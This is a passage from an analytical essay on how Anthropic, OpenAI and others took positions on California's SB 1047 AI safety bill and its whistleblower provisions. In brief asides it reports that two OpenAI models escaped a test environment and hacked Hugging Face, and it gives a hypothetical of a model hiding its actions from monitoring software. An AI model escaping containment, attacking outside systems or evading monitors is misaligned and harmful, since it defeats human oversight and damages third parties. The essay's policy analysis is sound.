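Critics of SB 1047 often argued that Congress should handle the issue. Amodei agreed that, in theory, threats to national security might be best handled at the federal level, but he feared that Congress "simply will not" act in time. He suggested that California could use guidance from the AI Safety Institute, a new federal office that was working with Anthropic and other developers. The amended bill already required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with the institute's.

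Finally, he named three things any law on frontier models should do: make safety practices transparent, give companies an incentive to make them effective, and minimize collateral damage. By his account, SB 1047 did well on the first two, and most of his complaints were about the third. He offered these principles for SB 1047 and any laws that might come "instead or in addition", so Newsom could have agreed with all three and still vetoed the bill.

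### The missing word in the subject line

The subject line of the July letter was "SB 1047 (Wiener) - SUPPORT IF AMENDED", while in August it was just "SB 1047 (Wiener)". Amodei did not say in the August letter that Anthropic supported the bill, and he did not ask Newsom to sign or veto it. The July letter had left open whether Anthropic would support a partly amended bill, and the August letter did not settle that question.

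Some critics consider the subject line decisive. They argue that letters to a California governor normally say "support" or "oppose" there, and that Anthropic declined to support the bill by leaving the word out. They cite advice from advocacy groups, which recommend such labels and seem to believe that the governor's staff sort letters by them. That is evidence of a custom among people who lobby in Sacramento, which is weaker than an official rule. But Anthropic knew how to state a formal position, because it had done so in capital letters a month earlier.

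The fact that the bill had not yet passed seems a weak reason for Amodei not to have asked Newsom to sign it. One day after Amodei's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom that it "opposes" the bill and urged him to veto it if it passed (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

Much of the press nevertheless treated the August letter as support. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had announced support with some reservations, and Fortune (2024) wrote that Anthropic had "cautiously supported the bill". This is a natural reading, because if a bill's benefits probably outweigh its costs, signing it is probably better than vetoing it, and Newsom could infer that without Amodei saying so.

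The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, did not mention Anthropic in two press releases about the bill's passage, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The releases name the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters and quote all three sponsors. An endorsement from a frontier lab would have been useful to Wiener, so the omission is some evidence that his office did not count Anthropic's letter as support. It is only weak evidence, because the releases also leave out Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who had publicly backed the bill that same week, according to Fortune.

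Anthropic could have clarified its position after the Assembly vote, but it declined to comment beyond pointing to the letter, according to a news report carried by the site techyes. It thought the amended bill was probably worth having, but it never asked Newsom to sign it. "Cautious support" is a fair summary of the company's opinion but a misleading description of its formal position. Anthropic was more direct about SB 53, Wiener's next attempt at an AI safety law. KQED reported in September 2025 that the company had endorsed it.

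## OpenAI's opposition and the staff who disagreed with it

On August 21, the day Amodei wrote to Newsom, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter with "OPPOSE" in the subject line and copied the governor. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of making frontier AI safe but argued that this was the federal government's job.

### The case for leaving it to Washington

Kwon's best argument was about weapons of mass destruction. He thought the risk that AI models would help people make them was a national security matter, best handled by the federal agencies that already employ the experts, such as the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. Judging a lab's tests for biological misuse requires knowing which steps in making a weapon are hard, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of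 global affairs, made this point more directly a year later in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He wrote that some testing requires sensitive information and security expertise, and that a state "simply cannot do" it.

Kwon added that such experts are scarce. If California competed with Washington to hire them, each government would have fewer, and the country might end up worse protected.

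This is a better argument against state enforcement than against the rest of the bill. SB 1047 did not require California to test any models, and it tied the state's guidance to guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. But if the Attorney General had sued over a weak test for biological weapons, a state judge might have had to decide whether the test was good enough.

Kwon also warned against a "patchwork of state laws". A lab usually releases the same model across the country, so if several states demanded different tests and reports, it would have to satisfy them all. He thought a single set of federal rules would be better for innovation and would better position the United States to lead on global standards. He also noted that decisions about open-source models overlap with export controls, which are a federal matter.

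In 2024 the patchwork of state laws was still a prediction. California's SB 53, enacted a year later, was the first law of its kind in the country, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that New York and Illinois followed with laws that had nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. States can evidently avoid a patchwork by copying each other, although the next state doesn't have to.

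Finally, Kwon warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted a member of Congress who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. He did not estimate what the bill would cost OpenAI or identify any particular duty that would make people leave.

Kwon argued that the federal government was already acting, citing the voluntary commitments that leading labs had made to the White House in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He said one bill would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would widen access to AI tools, and the third would train more AI workers. He did not claim that any of these bills would require a lab to test a model before releasing it, so OpenAI was asking California to defer to federal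 rules that did not yet exist.

### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener answered the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office. He said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and inferred that the company accepted the core requirements as "reasonable and implementable".

That was an exaggeration, because Kwon objected that specific provisions gave a state responsibility for national security risks. He named the SSPs, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, which would have overseen the state's work under the bill. But Wiener was right about the duties on developers. Kwon did not call any of them unreasonable, badly drafted or too expensive. He did not mention audits, incident reports, whistleblowers or the amendments that the Assembly had adopted two days earlier.

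Wiener's inference was even weaker. Kwon had offered to outline "some of our key concerns", so his silence about a provision did not mean that OpenAI accepted it.

Wiener agreed that a federal law would be ideal but doubted that Congress would pass one. He said California would never have passed its data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. The tech industry had predicted an exodus then too, he said, and it never happened. Moving its headquarters out of California would not have exempted a company from SB 1047, which applied to anyone doing business in the state. A company could have avoided the law by withholding its models from Californians, but it would have lost its customers in the most populous state.

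Wiener answered the security argument by citing endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programs. Their support showed that some people with the expertise Kwon thought California lacked wanted the state to go ahead, though it did not give the state that expertise.

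### How OpenAI differed from Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on August 21, but the letters have little in common beyond a preference for federal rules. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) listed both companies as opponents of the bill, which by then was wrong about Anthropic.

Anthropic did not expect Congress to act in time, so it was willing to let California go first. OpenAI did not say how long Congress might take, or what should protect the public in the meantime. Kwon thought the states should deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centers and power plants.

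Anthropic told Newsom that companies like itself could feasibly comply with SB 1047, but Kwon did not say whether OpenAI could. It would have been awkward for him to say no, because OpenAI had already promised to do much of what the bill required and had published a safety plan.

Anthropic had sent legislators 15 requested changes, many specific enough to draft from, while Kwon's letter requested none. He thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, so OpenAI may have suggested changes in private. But his main objection was to a state regulating frontier models at all, and no amendment could have met that objection without gutting the bill.

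### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta, which had released its Llama models for anyone to download, argued that developers would stop sharing their work if they were held responsible for everything other people did with it. Meta's complaint was more specific than Kwon's, since the bill held the original developer responsible for copies that others had altered only modestly. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported the bill.

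### The former employees' answer

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI that year, replied to Kwon's letter the next day. Saunders had been on the technical staff, and Kokotajlo had worked on policy. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and the leaders of both houses that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's opposition. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and left because they no longer trusted it to do so.

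They replied to Kwon that the federal efforts he cited did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that if Congress ever passed a serious law, it could override California's. This is a good answer to the worry about a patchwork, because it means SB 1047 would not have stood in the way of the federal rules OpenAI said it wanted. They called the predicted exodus "contrived" and said OpenAI had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act and then stayed.

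Like the Assembly's privacy committee, Saunders and Kokotajlo thought the bill mostly held labs to promises they had already made. They gave examples of why OpenAI's word alone was not enough. The company had pressed departing staff to give up the right to criticize it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars, a policy OpenAI says it has since dropped. They also wrote that GPT-4 had been released early in India, in violation of OpenAI's own safety procedures.

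Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early version of an OpenAI model without the required approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That seems doubtful for GPT-4, which was too small to be a covered model. The whistleblower section also applied to smaller models, but an employee would have needed reason to think that this one posed a risk of critical harm. The case better supports Kokotajlo's broader point that a company under commercial pressure may not follow its own procedures.

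The two men disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but they contrasted its specific concerns and willingness to reconsider with what they called OpenAI's fearmongering. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI disputed their account of its position.

### The employees who signed in September

Some people who still worked at the labs also disagreed with their employers. On September 9, with the bill on its way to Newsom, current and former employees of several frontier labs published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number of signers at around 120, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put it at 113.

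The San Francisco Standard, quoted by Tech.co, counted 37 signers who worked at companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. That breakdown does not cover Anthropic or xAI. The other signers included former employees and people who withheld their names.

The signers wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for labs to test their most powerful models for severe harms and to adopt reasonable safeguards. They included 15 colleagues of Kwon, who had avoided the question of feasibility. Other signers included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling smarter-than-human AI; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed, personally giving the bill the clear support that his company's letter had not.

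The fifteen signers were a small fraction of OpenAI's staff, but their number is weak evidence of what the rest thought. Signing meant contradicting an employer in public, and some who agreed probably kept quiet. The signers also had a personal stake in the bill, which would have protected them if they reported dangerous work.

### Altman's testimony

The charge of hypocrisy rested mainly on what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a year earlier. In May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider creating an agency to grant and revoke licenses for the most capable AI models. Two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later quoted him in a letter to him as calling it "vital" that companies meet safety requirements, including "internal and external testing prior to release".

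Licensing would have been much stricter than SB 1047. A licensed lab needs the government's permission to go ahead, whereas under the California bill a lab would have decided for itself whether to release a model and defended that decision later if the state sued. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was "on the table".

OpenAI could fairly say that its position was consistent, since Altman had asked for a federal agency and Kwon was still asking for federal rules. But 15 months after the hearing, OpenAI was endorsing federal bills that, as Kwon described them, imposed no safety duties on it, and opposing the state bill that did. Whatever OpenAI intended, its preference for federal rules meant that its safety commitments stayed voluntary in 2024.

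### OpenAI and state laws after 2024

OpenAI continued to argue for federal rather than state regulation through 2025. That August, Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also lobbied against SB 53, which Newsom signed in September. PPC Land reported that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability for mass casualties, and that its representative again warned of a patchwork of state laws.

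OpenAI's position then shifted. In July 2026 two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Constantin reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. The next month OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory federal rules but urged states to keep legislating until Congress acted, and endorsed four more California bills. He hoped that matching state laws would become a national standard for Congress to adopt, which he called "reverse federalism". He said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had made OpenAI reconsider some of the bills. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is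 not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile helping to fund a political group that wanted a national framework to override state AI laws.

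## The case that a safety-minded company helped

With OpenAI, Google and Meta against SB 1047, its supporters needed a frontier lab to say something good about it, and many had expected Anthropic to do so. In the summer of 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, wrote that they had understood the plan was for Anthropic to get "a seat at the table" by becoming one of the big players, then use that power to argue for safer policies.

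### The "seat at the table" theory

Under this theory, people who fear an AI catastrophe build the technology themselves because other companies would build it anyway, and lawmakers would otherwise hear mostly from developers who worried less. A company at the frontier gets meetings with lawmakers and can explain from experience which rules are workable. When its competitors warn that a law would ruin the industry, it can reply that it expects to obey the law and stay in business. Nonprofits can also argue that the industry would survive, but this is less convincing because they would not be paying for compliance.

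Amodei made his own version of this argument in November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. After about five years at OpenAI, he had concluded that arguing with someone else's vision of how to develop AI was unproductive, and that leaving with people he trusted to do it differently was better. If customers and recruits liked the result, he said, other companies would copy it. He called this a "race to the top" and said it didn't matter who won, as long as all the companies copied each other's good practices.

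Imitation is voluntary, so Amodei also wanted some "surgical regulation". He hoped the RSP would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding rules. SB 1047 nearly put such rules into law less than a year after Anthropic published the RSP.

Anthropic had access to Wiener, who accepted many of its proposals. But OpenAI had access too, and thanked Wiener's staff for months of engagement. The theory therefore depends on a safety-minded company using its access differently than other companies do.

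Amodei seems to have seen a modest role for Anthropic. According to Video Highlight's summary, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*, he suggested on the podcast Econ 102 that the company could contribute informed analysis instead of taking sides. He also dismissed companies' threats to leave California as a negotiating tactic. That was useful to the bill's supporters, because OpenAI had just warned Wiener of an exodus. But many of them had hoped for more than analysis without a recommendation.

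### How supporters received the August letter

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, thought that Anthropic's letter to Newsom might decide whether the bill became law. He wrote that every other top AI company had opposed it, and that a frontier lab saying it wouldn't be a disaster undermined the opponents' "sky is falling" attitude. Mowshowitz collected this reaction and others in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024). Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, praised Anthropic for explaining the bill's "importance, urgency, and feasibility". A commentator posting as Simeon called the letter a big deal and said people must applaud it.

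Hendrycks was not neutral, because his center's advocacy arm had sponsored the bill. Such praise is better evidence of how supporters felt than of the letter's effect on Newsom. Supporters did use the letter, though. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, cited Anthropic's verdict on the bill's costs and benefits alongside the support of Hinton, Bengio and Musk. Aaronson was disagreeing with the position of OpenAI, his former employer.

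Mowshowitz was grateful for the letter but not satisfied. He thought its details were much more favorable than its cautious introduction and would have suited a full endorsement. He took the letter to mean that SB 1047 was a good choice if Newsom intended to sign any AI law with real force. He was baffled that a company expecting very powerful AI soon was so afraid of enforcement before harm occurred, and he wished Anthropic were a company from which such a letter would be disappointing. He rejected Anthropic's description of the amended bill as "halfway" to what it wanted, estimating that the company had won at least 75 percent of its requests, weighted by importance.

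The comments on LessWrong were similarly mixed. One reader was "really happy" with the letter and thought its concerns were fair, but wished that Anthropic had endorsed the bill and suspected that conflicts of interest were part of the reason it hadn't. Another thought the letter was good overall but objected that it discussed only the misuse of AI. This omission is serious because many people in the AI safety community worry most about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and Anthropic had warned in its July letter that models might act destructively by themselves. If a safety-minded company's involvement in policy is valuable because lawmakers hear about neglected dangers, Amodei passed up a chance to tell Governor Newsom about one.

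After the veto, Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among rationalists, wrote a history of the campaign based largely on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. He wrote that Anthropic "dithered" over an earlier version but "ultimately came out in support" once legislators had taken its feedback into account. Anthropic didn't go that far. Mowshowitz reported that Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads its policy work, had introduced the letter with the words "This isn't an endorsement". Alexander's description shows that the letter could serve as support among sympathetic readers even though Anthropic had said it wasn't an endorsement.

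Alexander was more excited about Elon Musk's support. The bill's opponents in Silicon Valley portrayed it as the work of Democrats who wanted to crush progress, and that was hard to say of Musk. This is the "seat at the table" argument applied to Musk instead of Anthropic. Amodei later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic was the only AI company to have been positive about the bill "in a very detailed way", while Musk had "tweeted briefly". He was right about the detail, but Musk had written that California should probably pass the bill, and Amodei never recommended that in his letter.

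Mikhail Samin, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, concedes part of the case. In a long 2025 attack on the company's trustworthiness, he accused it of trying to kill SB 1047 but wrote that its August letter did more good than silence would have done. He also gave Anthropic and xAI some credit for weakening the claim that the bill would be disastrous. These concessions carry more weight than praise from the bill's sponsors because Samin is so hostile to the company. Citing unnamed people, he also claimed that Anthropic behaved better than other labs only because its own staff pressured it. If he is right, the argument that a safety-minded company helped still holds, but the credit belongs more to its safety-minded employees than to its leaders.

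### What opponents made of it

The letter changed few opponents' minds in public. According to Mowshowitz, one prominent opponent called for a boycott of Anthropic in a post with more than 600,000 views, citing the company's verdict on the bill and accusing it of being behind the legislation. The investor Garry Tan warned that Anthropic's customers would notice how "decelerationist" it was, a term of abuse for people who want to slow AI down. Even Brian Chau, who also opposed the bill, was uncomfortable with the hostility.

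Many opponents claimed that SB 1047 was a plot by big AI companies to keep out smaller ones. Alexander enjoyed watching three of the biggest companies come out against the bill, which he thought disproved the claim. Anthropic's favorable letter revived it, a side effect that supporters of the theory tend to overlook. Although a frontier lab's support for a law makes predictions of ruin less believable, it also adds to suspicions of a plot.

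Predictions of ruin also continued. Two years later, the investor David Sacks argued that a regulator for AI would hold back American companies and give China an advantage. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses.

### Would the bill have been good for Anthropic?

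A LessWrong commenter answered the suspicion of a plot by arguing that a purely selfish Anthropic would have supported SB 1047 from the start. The bill might have made running a frontier lab less profitable, the commenter wrote, but Anthropic was perhaps better placed to comply than any of its competitors and could have gained if the law held them back. On this reasoning, its objections in July must have had some other motive.

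The first half of this argument is plausible. Anthropic already had the RSP and was used to working under it. Meta had not published such a plan by the summer of 2024. It also had more to fear from the rules on altered copies, because anyone could download its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had plans, so Anthropic's advantage over them would have been much smaller.

The second half of the commenter's argument is weaker, because the bill's July text also carried risks for Anthropic, which could not know whether a court would find its RSP adequate. The best law for the company would arguably have made every lab publish a plan, as Anthropic already did, while stopping the state from judging the plan's contents. Anthropic's July proposal was close to that. The commenter's argument shows that Anthropic had commercial reasons both to support and to oppose the bill. This rules out the simplest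 accusation of self-interest, but not the subtler one that Anthropic sought the law that suited it best.

The boycott call and Tan's warning about customers suggest that speaking well of the amended bill had its own drawbacks for Anthropic. It also put the company at odds with Google, one of its investors.

### Doubts raised at the time

People in the community were much more critical of the July letter. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who described the "seat at the table" wrote that the letter seemed to "significantly undermine" Anthropic's whole reason for existing. The commenter asked for the strongest case for the letter and had not yet heard anyone in the AI safety community defend it. This was one person's impression, from before the warmer reception in August.

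The comment appeared under an essay that rejected the theory altogether, which The Nonlinear Library also released in audio as *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024). The essay argues that only investors and large technology companies can pay to keep a lab at the frontier, and that they will not spend billions on a model its developer might withhold for altruistic reasons. A lab must therefore chase profit or fall behind and lose the influence that justified building AI. The essay's example is OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, when Microsoft came close to taking most of the company's staff and computing power within hours. It concludes that people should treat the labs' policy work as ordinary corporate lobbying.

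On this view, even the spread of the RSP is a bad sign. Supporters of the theory see it as a voluntary plan on its way to becoming law, but the essay warns that legislators who start from the companies' own plans will mostly consider rules the companies can accept or evade.

In a separate discussion, a LessWrong commenter argued that this kind of reasoning overstated the pressure. The commenter said that competition is not so perfect that any lab making sacrifices for safety goes bankrupt, and that Anthropic's leaders have beliefs of their own. The letters of August 21 give some support to this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both depended on money from technology giants but only OpenAI opposed the bill.

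Someone on LessWrong also offered the defense of the July position that the forum commenter had asked for. They argued that the new state agency might have issued guidance that did little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that labs with a financial incentive to avoid one might have made better decisions without it. Another commenter replied that labs could always do more than the guidance recommended. This person suspected that the agency would be worth having even if the chance of good guidance were only 20 to 40 percent, though they had not done a full calculation. That view assumes that poor guidance would be mostly useless, whereas Anthropic feared that it would lock labs into poor practices.

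Other critics looked at the company's behavior outside the two letters. In *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a LessWrong commenter complained that Anthropic's head of public communications kept warning about overregulation, and that the company had joined TechNet, one of the trade associations opposing SB 1047. The commenter wrote that a responsible lab would be pushing for strong policies. Membership associated Anthropic with TechNet's lobbying against the bill, though companies don't agree with their trade associations about everything.

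The most damaging claim was also the least well supported. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum said Anthropic's policy advocacy was bad, and worse in private than in public. A follow-up comment attributed this to "a few DC and EU people", who had said that Anthropic and other companies opposed regulation more firmly in private than their public statements suggested. The writer had tried to get one of them to say so on the record, but they declined. Another commenter had heard similar things, and also that Anthropic was using its reputation for safety to influence others who shared its concerns.

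These reports are secondhand and anonymous. They do not identify a meeting or a bill, and the sources were in Washington and Europe, not Sacramento. If true, they would matter a great deal because of the same credibility that made the August letter useful. A legislator who hears from Google that a safety rule is unworkable can attribute the complaint to self-interest, but would find it much harder to dismiss from a company known for worrying about catastrophe.

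## The case that Anthropic weakened the bill

Anthropic's critics made public charges that anyone can compare with the company's two letters and the bill's progress through the legislature. Most of these charges concern the July letter. There were also rumors about private lobbying, which nobody outside the meetings can test.

### Gutting the regulator

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. On August 5, 2024, the journalist Sigal Samuel quoted him in a Vox article, *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "gut the proposed state regulator" and prevent enforcement until after a catastrophe. Tegmark compared this to "banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials".

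Tegmark was right about the regulator, since Anthropic had asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division (FMD), but he was wrong about enforcement. Under Anthropic's proposal, the Attorney General could still have sued before any harm if a lab failed to write, publish or carry out a safety and security protocol (SSP), if it lied about one, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Samuel made the same mistake when she summarized the proposal as taking no action until something had already gone terribly wrong. Anthropic was partly responsible for this reading, because in the sentence she quoted it urged legislators to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes", and it gave the exceptions further down.

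Tegmark's comparison with the Food and Drug Administration makes SB 1047 sound stronger than it was. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, but under the July text a lab wouldn't have needed anyone's permission to release a model. The bill did resemble drug regulation in letting someone outside the company decide whether the testing was good enough. The analogy is fair on this point, because Anthropic wanted to leave that decision to the company unless a catastrophe brought the matter to court.

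Anthropic could reply that the FDA can demand clinical trials because researchers know how to run them, while AI safety had no equivalent in 2024. But Congress began regulating drug safety before testing methods were mature. It first required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people, and it didn't require well-controlled trials of effectiveness until 1962. The precedent is awkward for both sides, because the FDA did useful work with immature methods but got the power to do so only after a disaster.

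Other critics compared the bill to traffic law. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected to letting the state sue before any damage had occurred, and another answered that the law already does this with drunk driving. The first replied that drunk driving is itself a crime, and asked whether merely developing a model should be one too. SB 1047 would have penalized inadequate precautions but left companies free to build models.

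Mikhail Samin, whose 2025 essay attacked Anthropic's trustworthiness, added reckless driving to the list. It is a better match than drunk driving, because a breath test can measure drunkenness against a fixed limit and AI safety had no such limit. Recklessness has no numerical limit either, so courts apply a general standard to the facts. They would have applied "reasonable assurance" in much the same way, although they have had about a century of practice with drivers and none with frontier models.

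Samin also attacked Anthropic's reasons for distrusting a new agency. Anthropic had complained that the bill's enforcers lacked firsthand experience of developing frontier models. Samin answered that a state can hire people with that experience, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute, which has recruited researchers from frontier labs. California might have found this harder, given OpenAI's warning that experts were scarce, but Samin is right that governments don't have to remain inexperienced.

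He called it "ridiculous" to fear that the agency would hurt startups, since the bill's requirements applied only to frontier companies. That is mostly right, because the division could not have lowered the $100 million threshold, and few startups would have fine-tuned someone else's covered model enough to come under the safety rules. The rules might still have hurt startups indirectly by discouraging larger companies from releasing models that startups could build on.

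Samuel quoted Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, as having said a year earlier that "the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours", which is a strong argument against trusting companies to set their own standards. Anthropic wanted to change those incentives through liability, while Tegmark wanted a regulator to check the companies' work.

The August amendments kept the regulator in a reduced form inside an existing agency. They weakened enforcement more, because the state could only seek an injunction against a careless plan that had not yet caused harm or imminent danger.

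### Another chance for every committee

In the Vox article, Tegmark also accused Anthropic of introducing amendments that touched on the remit of every committee in the legislature, which would give each committee another chance to kill the bill. He called this "a cynical procedural move" and said it came straight from Big Tech's playbook. A LessWrong reader found this the most interesting part of the article and thought it would be "pretty bad" if true. Samin repeated the accusation in 2025.

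The timing of Anthropic's letter gives the charge little support. When Anthropic sent it on July 23, the Senate's committees had finished with the bill two months earlier, and the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees had both approved it. The deadline for policy committees like these to hear bills had passed on July 3, and the legislature was in recess until August 5. The Appropriations Committee was the only committee that still had to act. Anthropic addressed the letter to its chair and called it "the final committee".

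The rules of both houses of the California legislature allow them to return a heavily amended bill to a policy committee. With the session ending on August 31, another round of hearings could well have killed SB 1047. Tegmark spoke before the Appropriations Committee had decided anything, so his worry had some basis.

However, the bill was not sent back. The Assembly committee released it to the floor. Even the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), federal lawmakers who had raised serious concerns about SB 1047, acknowledged that the Assembly committee had amended it substantially. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, they complained that its "underlying construct" still had serious problems.

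Anthropic also could only propose amendments, not introduce them, and Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had strong reason to reject any that would reopen hearings he had already won. "Every committee" was an exaggeration too. Anthropic's requests covered an unusually wide range of subjects, including courts, labor law, state agencies and cloud computing, but so did the bill, and many of the requests would have deleted parts of it.

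None of this shows what Anthropic intended. Samin reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill might make American AI less competitive and that the company preferred more adaptable rules aimed at frontier safety. The spokesperson's response explains why Anthropic wanted changes but does not address the procedural accusation. Still, if Anthropic had been trying to stall the bill in committee, it would have done better to send its list in June, when the policy committees were still at work.

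### What employees could report

The charge that Anthropic tried to weaken whistleblower protections is much better supported. The July text would have barred developers from silencing employees who wanted to tell the state about a dangerous model, even if the company had broken no law. Anthropic asked legislators to protect only reports of false statements about a safety and security protocol (SSP) and failures to comply with one.

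Suppose an engineer sees a new model hiding its actions from the monitoring software. The company's SSP doesn't test for this, and the company has followed the SSP and described it honestly. Under the July text, the company could not have stopped the engineer from reporting this to the Attorney General. Anthropic's amendment would not itself have banned the report, but it would have removed the engineer's protection under the bill, and the company might have been able to enforce a confidentiality agreement or fire them.

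Anthropic gave two reasons. It feared "spurious" whistleblowing that would leak intellectual property or disrupt companies over matters with little connection to catastrophe. It also thought whistleblower protection should match enforcement, so if the state could act only on false statements and broken promises, the law should protect employees who reported those.

The second reason doesn't fit Anthropic's proposal, which also let the Attorney General sue over an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. An employee might well be the first to notice such a risk, yet the whistleblower amendment didn't cover it.

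A LessWrong user who reviewed the July letter request by request sympathized with the worry about leaks, because a leaked model or method could be dangerous. In Anthropic's defense, the reviewer said that a company with many employees will probably have at least one who wildly misjudges a model that everyone else thinks is safe. But the reviewer thought the solution was to limit the damage from mistaken reports. Someone who replied agreed that the risk of a bad report was real but considered it much smaller than the risk that a company would do something dangerous despite its staff's concerns. The bill's July text also limited the danger of leaks by protecting reports to state officials but not to newspapers or competitors.

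Anthropic said it didn't intend to limit existing protections under California's Labor Code. Those mainly cover employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and much of what people fear from AI was legal in 2024. The California State Assembly's June analysis of the bill had opened with this problem, quoting an open letter by current and former OpenAI employees. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks.

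Anthropic's contracts made its request look worse. In the same month, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said publicly that Anthropic had used severance agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing the company or revealing that restriction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the practice conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose the terms. Habryka called that claim a lie, and Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one of the agreements, confirmed that his had explicitly forbidden him to mention it.

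The company later made some of this official. Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that added a procedure for reporting noncompliance. The update also committed Anthropic not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These were real improvements, but Anthropic could change them whenever it liked, and it could not have changed a statute that way.

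Anthropic's July request to narrow the protections failed, apart from the concession on contractors, so the company did little to weaken this part of the bill. It still wanted them narrower in August, when it called them "overly expansive" and "subject to abuse" in its letter.

### Loss of control and the three-year forecast

Some readers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum thought the letters didn't match Anthropic's stated beliefs. One complaint was that the letters neglected loss of control, the danger that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people running it and nobody will be able to stop it.

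This complaint is only partly true of the July letter. Anthropic named two kinds of catastrophic risk, misuse and "the potential for AI systems to act autonomously in destructive ways", and argued that developers can train models not to behave destructively. But the deterrence model was mostly about misuse, and its main example was a terrorist with a laptop. The complaint applies more to Amodei's August letter, which left out loss of control altogether even though SB 1047's definition of critical harm explicitly covered it.

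Samin makes a broader accusation in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, writing that Jack Clark talks about alignment (making AI systems do what people want) in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on the risk of human extinction when he meets officials. Samin doesn't name the officials and tells readers to ask them. Amodei's August letter fits the accusation, but Anthropic's July letter, also written to a public official, counts somewhat against it.

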